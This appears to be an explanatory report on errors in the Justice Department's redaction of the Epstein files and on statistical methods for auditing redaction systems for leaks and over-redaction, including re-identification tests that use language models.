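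Annie Farmer, who has accused Epstein of abuse, told NPR about documents that listed 50 names with only one redacted. Software could easily have flagged such a list for a second review, because the one redaction shows that a reviewer knew the list was sensitive.

The survivors' information stayed public after the files were taken down. In the California case, they say that Google and xAI continue to republish it. The two companies and the department have asked the court to dismiss the claims. Law360 reports that they argue the disclosure wasn't wilful, but that argument, even if correct, wouldn't make the information private again.

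According to Katersky and Hill (2026), in *DOJ say it's making 'substantial progress' reviewing additional Epstein files for release*, the department has also agreed to redact a victim's identifying details on request, even if they are available in a public court file. That is sensible, because a name in an obscure court record is much harder to find than the same name in a searchable national archive. It also means that a system can't treat text as safe just because it was already public.

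### Names the department may have wrongly withheld

Phang sued on April 27, 2026, arguing that the department had also hidden far too much. The complaint cites a 119-page grand jury transcript that the department released fully blacked out. It also lists emails in which the department hid the names of people who appeared to be discussing girls or young women with Epstein.

On June 25 Judge Emmet Sullivan granted Phang a preliminary injunction. CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why* reports that the department had to remove redactions from several of the files or justify keeping them. The department had argued only that Phang had no right to sue, so Sullivan treated it as having conceded her other arguments for that motion, without deciding that each disputed redaction was unlawful.

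A week later the department declined to release more files and said its redactions were appropriate, as ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026) reports. It also asked for 60 days to consider an appeal if the judge ordered further releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ defends withholding more Epstein files, seeks 60-day extension from judge*.

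The table summarises the main disputes, using the account in Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026), which is sympathetic to Phang.

| Disputed material | The department's reason for withholding it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Names in at least six emails to Epstein | They protect victims | The emails suggest that the writers may have been accomplices |
| Three names under the heading "co-conspirators" in a 2019 email | The three people are victims | The same email lists victims in a separate section |
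| The sender and recipients of that email | They work in law enforcement | The law has no exception for them |
| Handwritten notes of four FBI interviews | They are similar to typed reports already released, and hard to redact safely | The department managed to redact the typed reports |
| Hundreds of thousands of foreign-language documents | Reviewing them isn't practicable | The law has no exception for them |

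The first two disputes are difficult because the same person can be both a victim and an accomplice. According to the review protocol, Epstein paid some victims to recruit other girls, and reviewers had to redact the names of all victims, "even victims who later became perpetrators". An email offering to introduce girls to Epstein could therefore come from a victim whose identity the law protects, or from an adult who was never a victim. A redaction system can't determine which from the email alone, so it should pass the email to someone who can check the investigators' records.

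In late July Sullivan ordered the department to hand over ten unredacted records and evidence for its explanations for private review, which let the judge test the redactions without exposing anyone. When it complied, the department admitted that it had wrongly redacted one of Epstein's own email addresses but defended nearly all its other redactions. Sullivan had not ruled on them by early August.

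Hiding Epstein's email address was a small but clear over-redaction, because the protocol exempted his addresses from its general rule to redact email addresses. A reviewer could have forgotten the exception, or a rule could have hidden every email address at once.

The department also withheld material for reasons that aren't among the law's five. It redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, such as the privilege for deliberative documents, and cited earlier Supreme Court decisions as justification. Reviewers also hid most government employees' names under a separate privacy law. The courts would have to decide whether those other laws still apply. A redaction system would need the answer before it started, because a mistake about which exemptions exist would affect every document.

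On September 16, Judge Sullivan rejected the explanation for the foreign-language documents and gave the department eight days to report that a review was under way, but declined to hold Blanche, by then the attorney general, in contempt. On October 28, an appeals court refused to pause the review. According to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026), the department still argues that Phang can't sue and that the law doesn't cover those documents. Starting the review doesn't oblige the department to release any particular record.

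Victims don't necessarily want more redaction overall. In *Request for Appointment of Special Master to Protect Victims* (2026), Haley Robson asked one of the New York judges, on behalf of a group of survivors, to appoint an independent official who would both protect victims and make the department comply with the disclosure law. A victim whose own name leaked can also be harmed when the files hide an abuser's name.

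### The missing log of redactions

The department has not published the justifications that the law requires for its redactions. In December it promised Congress a log of privileged material "in due course" and an explanation of the other redactions. In February it sent Congress a report with a four-paragraph summary of what it had redacted and why. It now argues that the report was enough. Phang has asked the court to fine the department $1,000 a day until it publishes a full log.

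A summary can't show whether a particular black box hides a victim, a government employee or a mistake. A log with one entry for each redaction would let readers look for patterns, such as a name redacted as a "victim" in one file but visible in another. It would also have helped the department find errors. Reviewers already had to select a legal basis for the redactions in each document, so the department should have much of the information needed for a log.

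Even a complete redaction log would leave out some decisions. *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear* (Rye, 2026), a critical blog post, points out that reviewers made no redactions in documents they tagged as duplicates, irrelevant, unreadable or foreign-language. The department withheld those documents whole, so there were no redactions to justify. The protocol told reviewers to treat victims' school records and yearbooks as irrelevant, although the law has a specific exemption for private files.

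Rye suspects that this explains most of the gap between the 6 million pages collected and the 3.5 million released. Much of it could be harmless, because the department deliberately collected too much and found many duplicates. But nobody outside the department can check this without knowing how many pages received each tag. A redaction system should record a reason for every document it leaves out as well as every span it hides.

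### Whether AI caused the errors

On November 20, 2026, Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* reported that, according to a sworn declaration in Phang's case, staff reviewed the files on Everlaw, a document-review platform for lawyers that offers generative AI tools. The article describes instructions for applying redactions in batches, but it was unclear whether reviewers had used the AI tools.

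Phang (2026) went further, writing that Blanche had admitted using AI software "to redact & withhold documents". The evidence reported so far doesn't support this. A lawyer can read a document in Everlaw and draw a black box by hand without using the software's AI features.

Michael Popok, a trial lawyer and podcast host, makes a similar claim about translation in Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026). He argues that the department "probably used" Everlaw's bulk translation feature and so knew what the foreign-language files contained. He is speculating, but the existence of such a feature weakens the argument that a first reviewer couldn't practicably tell what those documents were about. A rough machine translation might not be good enough for deciding on redactions, but it could well show whether a document mentions Epstein.

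Popok also disputes that the declaration was sworn under penalty of perjury, which would affect how much weight the judge should give it. Sullivan had ordered the department to produce its administrative record, the documents behind its decisions, by December 1. According to Popok, the record it filed was only a page and a half long and consisted mostly of public laws, court filings and a few short memos. If so, it would contain little about how the department used its software.

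Most of the known errors can be explained without AI. The department's list of names was incomplete, its highlighting didn't work on images, and hundreds of people made separate decisions about copies of the same document. AI tools could have made these problems better or worse, depending on how staff used them.

### Checks on the finished file

Several simple checks would probably have caught many of these failures. An office should run them on the exact files it plans to publish, since converting or combining files can bring back text removed from an earlier version.

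1. **Extract all the text.** Software should pull out everything the file contains, including hidden layers, comments, attachments and descriptive data such as the title. It should then search for every phrase the office meant to delete. Any match should stop the release. This would have caught the Manafort filing. For a document that arrived already redacted, the office may not know what the hidden phrases are, so the software should instead look for any text underneath a black box.
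2. **Read the pages as images.** Text extraction finds nothing in a scan or photograph. The office should also run optical character recognition on a picture of each finished page and search the results for names on its list. This could have found names in the images where the department's highlighting didn't work.
3. **Compare duplicate copies.** Software can line up copies of the same email and flag any passage that is visible in one and hidden in another. In the example with five reviewers, this would catch the leak unless all five had missed the number, which would happen once in 100,000 times if their mistakes were independent. The comparison also finds over-redactions, such as a date that only one reviewer hid.
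4. **Search the whole release again whenever the list changes.** A new nickname or email address should trigger a search of everything, including files already published. The search should look for first names and surnames separately and then check whether a reader could put them together.
5. **Search for text that should be visible.** The office can keep a second list of items it must not redact, such as Epstein's email addresses, and look for them among the deleted phrases. This would have caught the mistake that the department admitted to Sullivan.
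6. **Remove clues from the gaps.** Instead of leaving a gap as long as the missing name, software can insert a label of fixed length and lay out the line again. FOIA's duty to show the amount of deleted text doesn't apply where that would reveal the protected information.

Some of these searches will return many false matches. The department left a few victims' courtroom pseudonyms, such as "Kate", off its list because they are very common first names. Redacting every "Kate" would cause many over-redactions, but ignoring them all could expose a witness, so a person should review those matches, starting with documents that mention the trial.

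Comparing copies shows that two reviewers disagreed but not which one was right, so someone has to decide. If the office automatically applied the stricter decision, a single over-redaction would spread to every copy. It is safer to hide the passage in every copy until a reviewer decides, then apply that decision to all of them.

The office could also let victims' lawyers search a planned release for their clients' names before publication. The lawyers in the Epstein case found many of the errors within days of the January release, so earlier access could have prevented much of the harm. To protect other victims, the search tool could show each lawyer only the passages that match that lawyer's clients.

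All these searches depend on the office knowing what to look for. A victim whom nobody has identified won't be on any list, and if every reviewer missed her name, it will be visible in every copy, so comparing copies won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to read a sample of the released text to find that kind of leak.

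## Auditing for leaks by sampling what was released

An auditor looking for leaks has to read text that the system left visible. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that checking only the items a system selects isn't enough. Their proof compares two cases, such as two releases with the same redactions, where all the visible text is harmless in one and sensitive in the other. An auditor who reads only the redacted passages sees the same evidence in both cases, so no number of correct redactions can rule out the release that leaks.

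The auditor should also sample whole pages instead of the candidate spans the system scored and released. If the detector never marked "who lives above the boiler room" as a candidate, a sample of candidates can't include it.

### How many pages an auditor has to read

Suppose the housing office plans to release a million pages. An auditor reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no leaks. If a share q of all the pages contained a leak, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the pages contain a leak. The auditor can quickly estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of pages read.

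That sounds reassuring, but 0.1% of a million pages is 1,000 pages. To rule out a smaller number, the auditor needs a clean sample of this size:

pages to read = N × (1 − δ^(1/m))

Here N is the number of pages in the release, m is the number of leaking pages to rule out, and δ is the acceptable chance of passing a release with m leaking pages. The table assumes a million pages, a δ of 5% and a reading time of two minutes a page.

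| Leaking pages to rule out | Pages to read without finding a leak | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 100 or more | 29,500 | 980 hours |
| 10 or more | 259,000 | 8,600 hours |
| 1 or more | 950,000 | 31,700 hours |

Except in the last row, the number of pages is roughly 3 × N/m. A cleverer audit can't avoid growth in proportion to N/m. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that if an audit wrongly passes a bad release at most 5% of the time and passes a leak-free one at least 95% of the time, it must read at least 0.9 × N/m pages of a leak-free release on average. To rule out ten leaks in a million pages, it must read at least 90,000 pages on average. The limit applies even if the auditor chooses each page based on the earlier ones and reads every redaction.

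The figures in the table are correct only if auditors notice every leak they read. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave study recognised only 66% of the relevant documents. If auditors recognised leaks at that rate and found none in 3,000 pages, they could conclude only that at most about 1,500 pages leak, rather than at most 1,000.

Finding one leak in a sample of 3,000 pages raises the upper limit from about 1,000 leaking pages to about 1,580. The office will want to correct the leak and perhaps change the detector, but it then needs a fresh sample, because the old one helped shape the new system.

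Repeating the audit until it passes isn't safe either. If 1,000 pages leak and the office corrects only the few that each audit finds, every new sample has about a 5% chance of being clean. Over ten audits, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An office that expects to need two rounds should allow a 2.5% chance of error in each, which requires reading about 3,700 pages each time.

### Why rare sensitive text makes recall hard to prove

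A limit on leaks doesn't show what share of the sensitive text the system caught. For that, the office also needs to know how much it caught:

recall ≥ amount caught / (amount caught + largest plausible amount missed)

The next table counts pages. A page is caught if the system hid all its sensitive text and missed if any remained visible. In each case, the auditor has read 3,000 of the million pages and found no leaks.

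| Pages caught | Recall is at least | Clean pages needed to show 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 95% | 2,800 |
| 2,000 | 67% | 27,900 |
| 500 | 33% | 105,000 |

The audit result is the same in every row. It can't rule out 1,000 leaks, which is few compared with 20,000 caught pages but twice as many as 500. An office with very little sensitive material may therefore be unable to afford an audit large enough to prove that its system is excellent, even if it is.

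If the office doesn't know how much of what it withheld was sensitive, it has to sample the withheld material too. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Auditors check 300 of the rejected sentences and find none relevant, so the software missed at most 853 relevant ones. They also check 500 selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so it caught at least 4,983. The two limits hold together with 95% confidence, so recall is at least 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered the recall limit to 79%.

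### Reading more pages near the threshold

Leaks are probably more common on pages where some visible text scored just below the threshold for redaction. An auditor can read more of these pages, as long as the office records each page's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

Suppose that 50,000 of the million pages have near-threshold text. The auditor reads 1,500 of these pages and 1,500 of the other 950,000. She finds six leaks in the near-threshold group and none in the other. Each near-threshold page in the sample represents about 33 pages, so she estimates that there are 200 leaks in total. An ordinary random sample of 3,000 pages would have included only about 150 near-threshold pages and would probably have found one leak or none.

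The office learns more about where the leaks are, but the guarantee is weaker. Only 1,500 pages now represent the other 950,000, which the detector classified as safe, so the 95% upper limit for the whole release is about 2,800 leaking pages.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used this kind of sampling to measure how well software found paragraphs about wages, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups and weighting the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for ordinary random sampling.

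Instead of using groups, an office can give every page its own chance of selection. Liskowski and Schmaus (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, use this formula for choosing database records to check:

chance on each draw = η × √score / (sum of all √scores) + (1 − η) / number of records

The setting η, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. The last term gives every record some chance of selection. Without it, the audit could miss a group of sensitive records that the model scores near zero, such as Hindi letters that the detector can't read well, and the recall estimate would then be too high.

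The correction is much less reliable if the office estimates the selection chances afterwards. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) tested this on sound recordings that researchers had selected because a model was unsure about them. One reweighting method produced an accuracy estimate no better than the uncorrected one. A redaction office would face the same problem if it estimated leaks from the spans it had already sent to reviewers.

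### Planting sensitive text

The office can avoid the problem of rarity by adding sensitive text itself. It inserts invented names, phone numbers and clues into copies of its documents, runs the system and counts how many of these planted spans it catches. If the system misses 6 of 300, its recall on them is 98%, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the long-run figure is at least 96%. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* used this approach to test three detectors on about 17,000 generated passages with known personal details.

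The result applies only to the planted text, which is often easier to find than real sensitive text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* warns that artificial examples can make results look too good if they lack the errors and ambiguity of real documents. In *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026), all the artificial notes with identifying details included a person's name, compared with 77% of the real test notes. About 15% of the real notes repeated an identifier, but none of the artificial ones did.

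*REDACT*, the multilingual benchmark, includes tools for checking whether detectors rank in the same order on artificial and real text, but its authors haven't yet measured how closely the two rankings match.

Planting real mistakes should reduce this bias. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments that tested software inspectors by putting back 15 to 29 defects people had originally made in each document. A redaction office could similarly collect the leaks found in earlier audits, change the names and numbers, and plant those. This would still test only for the kinds of leak the office already knew about.

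An audit that searches only for identifiers the office already has on file can also miss leaks. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* tested software on 500 mental health notes in 2012. The first part of the test left out misspelled identifiers and any that staff hadn't entered in the patient's record, which are probably the ones such software is most likely to miss.

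### Running a second detector

A second detector can find leaks directly. The office runs it on the text it plans to release, and people check whatever it flags. If both detectors process the original text independently, the overlap between them can also be used to estimate how much they both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, and *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies the method to unreported infections. The formula is:

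estimated total = (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

where a and b are the numbers of sensitive spans that each detector found and c is the number that both found.

Suppose an archive has 200 sensitive spans. The office's detector finds 180, the second detector finds 150, and 135 of these spans are found by both. The formula gives a total of 200. Together the detectors find 195, so the office correctly concludes that about five remain undetected.

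This works only if the detectors miss different things. If both tend to miss unusual names, the overlap might be 148 instead of 135. Together they would then have found 182 spans, and the formula would give a total of about 182. The office would conclude that almost nothing was left, even though 18 sensitive spans were still visible.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong on Colombian legal questions gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

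Buying the second model from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share some confident errors, although it compared them on only 46 questions. A different type of detector is a better choice, because *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that pattern rules, token-labelling models and large language models fail on personal data in complementary ways.

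False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the office's list were complete and correct but half of the second detector's flags were harmless, the formula would roughly double the true total. People therefore need to check the flags before counting them. Even then, the estimate is best used as a warning. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses it that way. Two searches flagged 49 and 56 items, with 30 in common, so the formula gave a total of about 91. The paper treats this as a likely underestimate because the searches were probably related.

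### Testing whether a reader can identify someone

An auditor who reads one page at a time may miss that a reader could identify a witness by combining details on the page with other information. A re-identification test checks for this by having a person or a language model try to name the people in the redacted text. The office can then compare the guesses with the originals.

In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li report such a test on 822 invented interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly online. The five best model setups correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then tested redaction on 143 interviews that at least one setup had already solved. Masking names and similar items with Presidio lowered the average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews.

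Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. It left ordinary phrases that together identified people, such as a job, a project and a period of time. Wen and Li then trained a small model to find such phrases, using records of earlier successful attacks. Removing the text it chose changed 2.64% of the characters and reduced the attacks' average success rate to 35.1%.

A model can identify someone without recovering the redacted details. In a small trial in *SurrogateShield* (2026), a language model recovered only 1.53% of the hidden values from messages with visible placeholders. An office that tested only whether a model could recover hidden values would greatly underestimate the risk to people like Maria.

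The success rates in *AgentDoxx* don't apply to the general public, because everyone in the test had already put personal details online. Identification rates have varied in studies of real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form. According to Wen and Li, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified 6 of 24 people who had mentioned specific research projects, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%, but couldn't confirm them without the true names.

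A test also goes out of date quickly. With names masked, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 26.6% of the 143 people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of that gap may be due to the size of the models. But a released document stays public while models improve, so an office should test with the strongest model it can and leave a margin for stronger ones.

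### Adding a statistical guarantee

A success rate describes one attacker's results on one set of documents. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, published in September, add a guarantee by producing a list of people for each document that is likely to include the right one. It uses the same ranking argument as the conformal thresholds for redaction. The housing office could apply it to its 400 tenants:

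1. Take 100 redacted witness statements whose authors the office knows.
2. Have the attacking software estimate, for each statement, how likely each tenant is to be the author.
3. Go down the tenants from most to least likely, adding up the probabilities until the true author is included, and record the total.
4. Sort the 100 totals from lowest to highest and take the 96th as the limit.
5. For a new statement, list the tenants in order of probability for as long as the running total stays within the limit.

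The list of possible authors will include the true author for at least 95% of new statements, on average. If the list for a statement contains only three tenants, the office should redact more of that statement.

Huang, Haffari and colleagues tested the method on two redacted versions of 1,268 legal cases. One version also hid indirect clues. The table gives the median length of the list.

| Attacker's information about each case | Standard redaction | Indirect clues also redacted |
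|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the record | 1,268 | 1,268 |
| Keywords | 1 | 4 |
| Text of the case | 1 | 1 |

The attacker usually couldn't rule anyone out with only basic facts, but could usually narrow the list to one name with the text of the case, even after the heavier redaction. An office therefore has to estimate what a likely reader already knows. A landlord, for example, may know a great deal about the tenants.

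A long list can also make a person seem better hidden than they are. In a test on 500 short biographies with 1,000 candidates, the median list had 264 names, but the attacker's first guess was right 36% of the time. The method guarantees that the list is long enough to include the right person, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone on it is equally likely. The office should also check how often the first guess is right.

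The guarantee holds only for the attacker and type of release that the office tested. When the researchers set the limit on one version of the legal cases and applied it to the other, the share of lists that included the right person fell from 96.5% to 92.3%. In a test on blog authors, changing how much the attacker had read lowered the share from 94.0% to 83.5%. The office has to repeat the test whenever it changes its redaction method or a stronger model appears.

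### Why the audit should come before the release

An office that waits for complaints instead of sampling its releases may miss leaks, because people can complain about a leak only if they see it, recognise it as a mistake and know whom to tell. Maria may never learn that the office released her email. A landlord who uses it to find her has good reason to keep quiet. Even if she does learn of the release, she might avoid complaining publicly because that would draw attention to her number.

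News reports are also a poor guide to leaks, because journalists look hardest at famous cases. The victims' lawyers in the Epstein case were searching for their clients' names, but most witnesses in a housing file have no lawyer doing that. Timothy B. Lee found failed redactions in court filings because he went looking for them, and some of the people exposed may never have known.

The share of leaks that people report is hard to measure, because counting the unreported ones requires an audit, which relying on complaints is supposed to avoid. If people reported one leak in 50, an office with 500 leaks would receive ten complaints and might think its system was nearly perfect.

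If the audit happens before release, the office can still prevent every leak the auditor finds. One missed number may also reveal a pattern, such as an unfamiliar format, that software can search for in the remaining pages. The office should therefore finish its automatic checks, second detector and re-identification tests first, correct what they find, and then draw the random sample from the exact files it is about to publish.

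## Auditing for over-redaction by sampling what was withheld

Anyone can check a published release for leaks by reading it. But to judge whether a redaction is justified, an auditor has to see the withheld text, which usually only the agency can provide. If the boiler email arrives with its last sentence blacked out, the journalist can't tell whether that sentence is an official's opinion or a fact about the valve that the office should have released.

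### How requesters can challenge a redaction

Each existing way to challenge a redaction puts the original in front of someone other than the requester.

| Route | Who reads the original | What the requester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal within the agency | Another official at the same agency | A second decision, often with little explanation |
| Vaughn index, in a lawsuit | The agency staff who write the index | A description of the withheld material and the reason for withholding it |
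| Private inspection, in a lawsuit | A judge | The ruling, and any text the judge orders the agency to release |
| Classification appeals panel | Officials from several agencies | A final decision, and any text the panel declassifies |

A requester has 90 days to appeal within the agency and can sue if the appeal fails or the agency doesn't answer in time. Once sued, the agency must usually produce an itemised justification for what it withheld, called a Vaughn index after a 1973 case. *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions* (Foster, 2026) describes how a law professor in that case had asked for government reports on personnel management. The government refused, claiming in general terms that the reports contained personal details. The professor couldn't dispute the details of documents he had never seen, so the D.C. Circuit required the government to justify its withholding item by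 item.

A judge can also read the originals privately, but this is slow when there are thousands of them. In *Meeropol v. Meese*, the court began to inspect the withheld documents agency by agency, then gave up and used a sample.

Classified records have a separate appeals route, through the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). It decides appeals from people who asked an agency to declassify something, and only the president can overrule it. The table combines results from ISCAP (2019) with the latest available figures, which come from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification.

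| Fiscal year | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld | Share with more text released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) released more text from about three-quarters of the documents it reviewed between 1996 and 2015, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017).

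### Why reversal rates don't measure over-redaction

Very few people contest a decision. Foster counts 889 FOIA lawsuits in 2024 against nearly 1.5 million requests, or about one lawsuit for every 1,700 requests. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that three-quarters of all classified redactions are unjustified.

The people who do contest decisions aren't typical either. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a core group of researchers and historians filed most of the declassification appeals before the panel. They probably know which records are likely to contain releasable material.

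Suppose two agencies each black out 10,000 passages, and 1,500 of the redactions are unjustified at the first agency and 200 at the second. Experienced researchers appeal 100 suspicious-looking redactions at each agency and win 75 of the appeals at each. Both agencies have a reversal rate of 75%, although their true error rates are 15% and 2%. The reversal rate could also be lower than the true error rate, since requesters can't read the hidden text and may contest the wrong passages.

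A reversal doesn't always mean the agency made a mistake, because a secret can be worth keeping for decades and then stop mattering. One of the appeals decided in 2024 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports a backlog of over 1,200 appeals, more than half of which are there because an agency missed a deadline. The panel decided 14 appeals in the 2024 fiscal year, and at that rate the backlog would take more than 80 years to clear.

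### Auditing a random sample

A random sample avoids the problem of who appeals, but the auditor needs access to the originals. The audit could work like this:

1. The office saves the originals and the redacted copies, and nobody may change either until the audit ends.
2. An auditor from outside the office draws 400 redactions at random, counting each document withheld whole as one redaction.
3. Two qualified people judge each redaction separately, without seeing the model's score, and a third settles disagreements.
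4. They count a redaction as unjustified only if no exemption covered the text when the office withheld it, or if releasing it would have caused no foreseeable harm.

If 60 of the 400 prove unjustified, the estimated error rate is 15%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. In a release with 100,000 redactions, that means between 11,500 and 18,500 unjustified ones. This audit is much cheaper than a search for rare leaks because the errors are common among the redactions it samples.

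The margin of error is larger if the auditor picks whole documents and checks every redaction in them, because one misunderstanding can cause many errors in the same document. Statisticians multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of redactions checked in each document and ρ measures how alike the redactions within a document are. With ten redactions per document and a ρ of 0.3, the margin grows from 3.5 to 6.7 points.

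Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly overrule 5% of justified redactions and miss 20% of unjustified ones, an observed rate of 15% unjustified redactions corresponds to a true rate of about 13%.

### What real audits found

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) carried out a large audit of this kind after the historian Matthew Aid and others complained that agencies were taking declassified records off the open shelves of the National Archives. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) examined 1,353 of at least 25,315 withdrawn records. It found that 64% clearly met the standard for classification, 24% clearly didn't, and 12% were questionable.

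The audit covered whole records rather than redactions, so the 24% isn't an estimate for redacted passages. But it shows what an auditor with access to the originals can discover. The share of clearly justified withdrawals ranged from 50% to 98% across different agencies' projects, which an overall average would have hidden. ISOO also found that the CIA had withdrawn many unclassified records to disguise which ones it was really protecting, a practice an outsider could hardly have detected from the missing records alone.

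Courts also use samples. When the journalist Raymond Bonner sued the State Department over 1,776 documents, the two sides agreed to test 63 of them. The department then released 19 of the 63 in full without explaining why it had redacted them before. Ginsburg wrote in *Raymond T. Bonner, Appellant, v. United States Department of State* (1991) that the department still had to justify those original redactions, because the 19 represented similar documents that it was still withholding. If an agency could quietly correct its sample, the sample would no longer show how it had handled the rest.

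The FBI did something similar in a later case, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020). According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, the bureau reviewed the sampled pages again, released more text on 94 of them and changed the exemptions on 95. The court criticised this but found at most 81 errors in 501 pages, or 16%, and didn't order the FBI to process all the records again. An earlier court had called an error rate of 25% "unacceptably high", but the D.C. Circuit has set no fixed limit.

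These court samples aren't always random. Bonner chose the 63 documents himself, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. Even a random sample of 63 would have a margin of about 11 points at an error rate of 25%, too wide to reliably distinguish 16% from 25%.

### Weighting by length and importance

Counting every black box equally can make over-redaction look minor. This invented breakdown of the 400 sampled redactions shows why.

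| Typical length | Redactions sampled | Unjustified | Words hidden | Words hidden without justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 300 | 24 | 600 | 48 |
| 40 words | 80 | 24 | 3,200 | 960 |
| 400 words | 20 | 12 | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 11,800 | 5,808 |

The unjustified redactions make up 15% of all redactions but hide 49% of the redacted words. The 49% figure depends mostly on 20 long redactions, so the auditor should sample more long passages and weight the results, as in a leak audit. Length also matters in ISCAP's 2024 results, where the panel fully released 61% of the documents, but those documents contained only 32% of the pages.

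The length of a redaction is a poor guide to its importance. Blacking out "not" in an official's sentence "we should not adopt it as it stands" hides only three letters but leaves the reader unsure whether the official supported the policy. The auditor can also weight each unjustified redaction by the harm the agency assigned to over-redacting that type of text.

### Comparing two releases of the same document

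Outsiders can sometimes read redacted text because an agency released the same page twice with different redactions. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified records, published a White House email that the same official had reviewed twice within weeks, deleting different parts each time. It also published a presidential directive that was released in full in 2010 and then heavily redacted in 2016.

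Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Redactions* describes a 1970 Atomic Energy Commission guide that the Department of Energy later released in two versions. One version hid only the lower passage and the other hid only the upper one, so a reader with both had the whole text.

Examples like these can't show how often reviewers disagree, because nobody publishes the pairs that match. There seems to be no published disagreement rate for government redactions. The closest measurement is from the 2010 e-discovery test, in which a review firm reversed itself on 13% of the messages it judged twice for privilege.

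A researcher could measure the rate of over-redaction by finding every duplicated page in a large release and counting the passages hidden in only one copy. If two reviewers each wrongly hide a harmless passage with probability w, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on a fraction 2w(1 − w) of harmless passages. A disagreement rate of 18% would imply that each reviewer wrongly hides about 10% of them.

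This method misses any error that both reviewers make, such as hiding every email address. It also depends on finding the pairs. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), a search system for journalists, matches pages that the government released with different redactions, but such pairs are easy to miss because the differences lower their similarity scores to near the cut-off. A search like this probably misses the pairs with the largest differences most often, which would make reviewers look more consistent than they are.

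Even without seeing any originals, researchers can measure how much a government redacts. *Shadows of Transparency* (2026) uses Dutch public records to build indicators of excessive redaction and of reliance on catch-all exemptions. A ministry may black out a lot because its records are sensitive, so these indicators can't prove over-redaction, but they can help an auditor decide where to take a larger sample.

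### What the system should record

A log lets an auditor trace an unjustified redaction back to its cause. For the phone number in the boiler email, an entry could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Span | Boiler email, characters 77 to 84 |
| Exemption and harm | Exemption 6; a tenant's landlord could identify and contact the tenant |
| Probability | Score of 0.30, corrected to 15% |
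| Thresholds in force | Ask a reviewer between 0.4% and 80% |
| Model version | Detector 2.1, with the March calibration |
| Human change | Clerk found no directory listing and withheld the number |
| Person responsible | Name and title of the official who approved the redaction |

The last item matters because FOIA requires an agency to name the people responsible for a denial, and a model can't take that responsibility. The system should also log the candidate spans it released, so that the office can work out which automatic decisions would change under another threshold.

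The log also shows whether the model's threshold is the problem. If reviewers added 45 of the 60 unjustified redactions themselves, changing the threshold would do little. The office would instead need to train the reviewers or clarify the rule they were applying.

### Whether a written reason explains the decision

FOIA requires agencies to give requesters the "reasons" for withholding text. Foster, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that agencies often send boilerplate instead. Courts don't make agencies produce a Vaughn index before a lawsuit, and many officials wrongly infer that any explanation will do. Foster thinks the law requires enough detail for a reasonable requester to judge whether the withholding is justified, which often takes only a few sentences.

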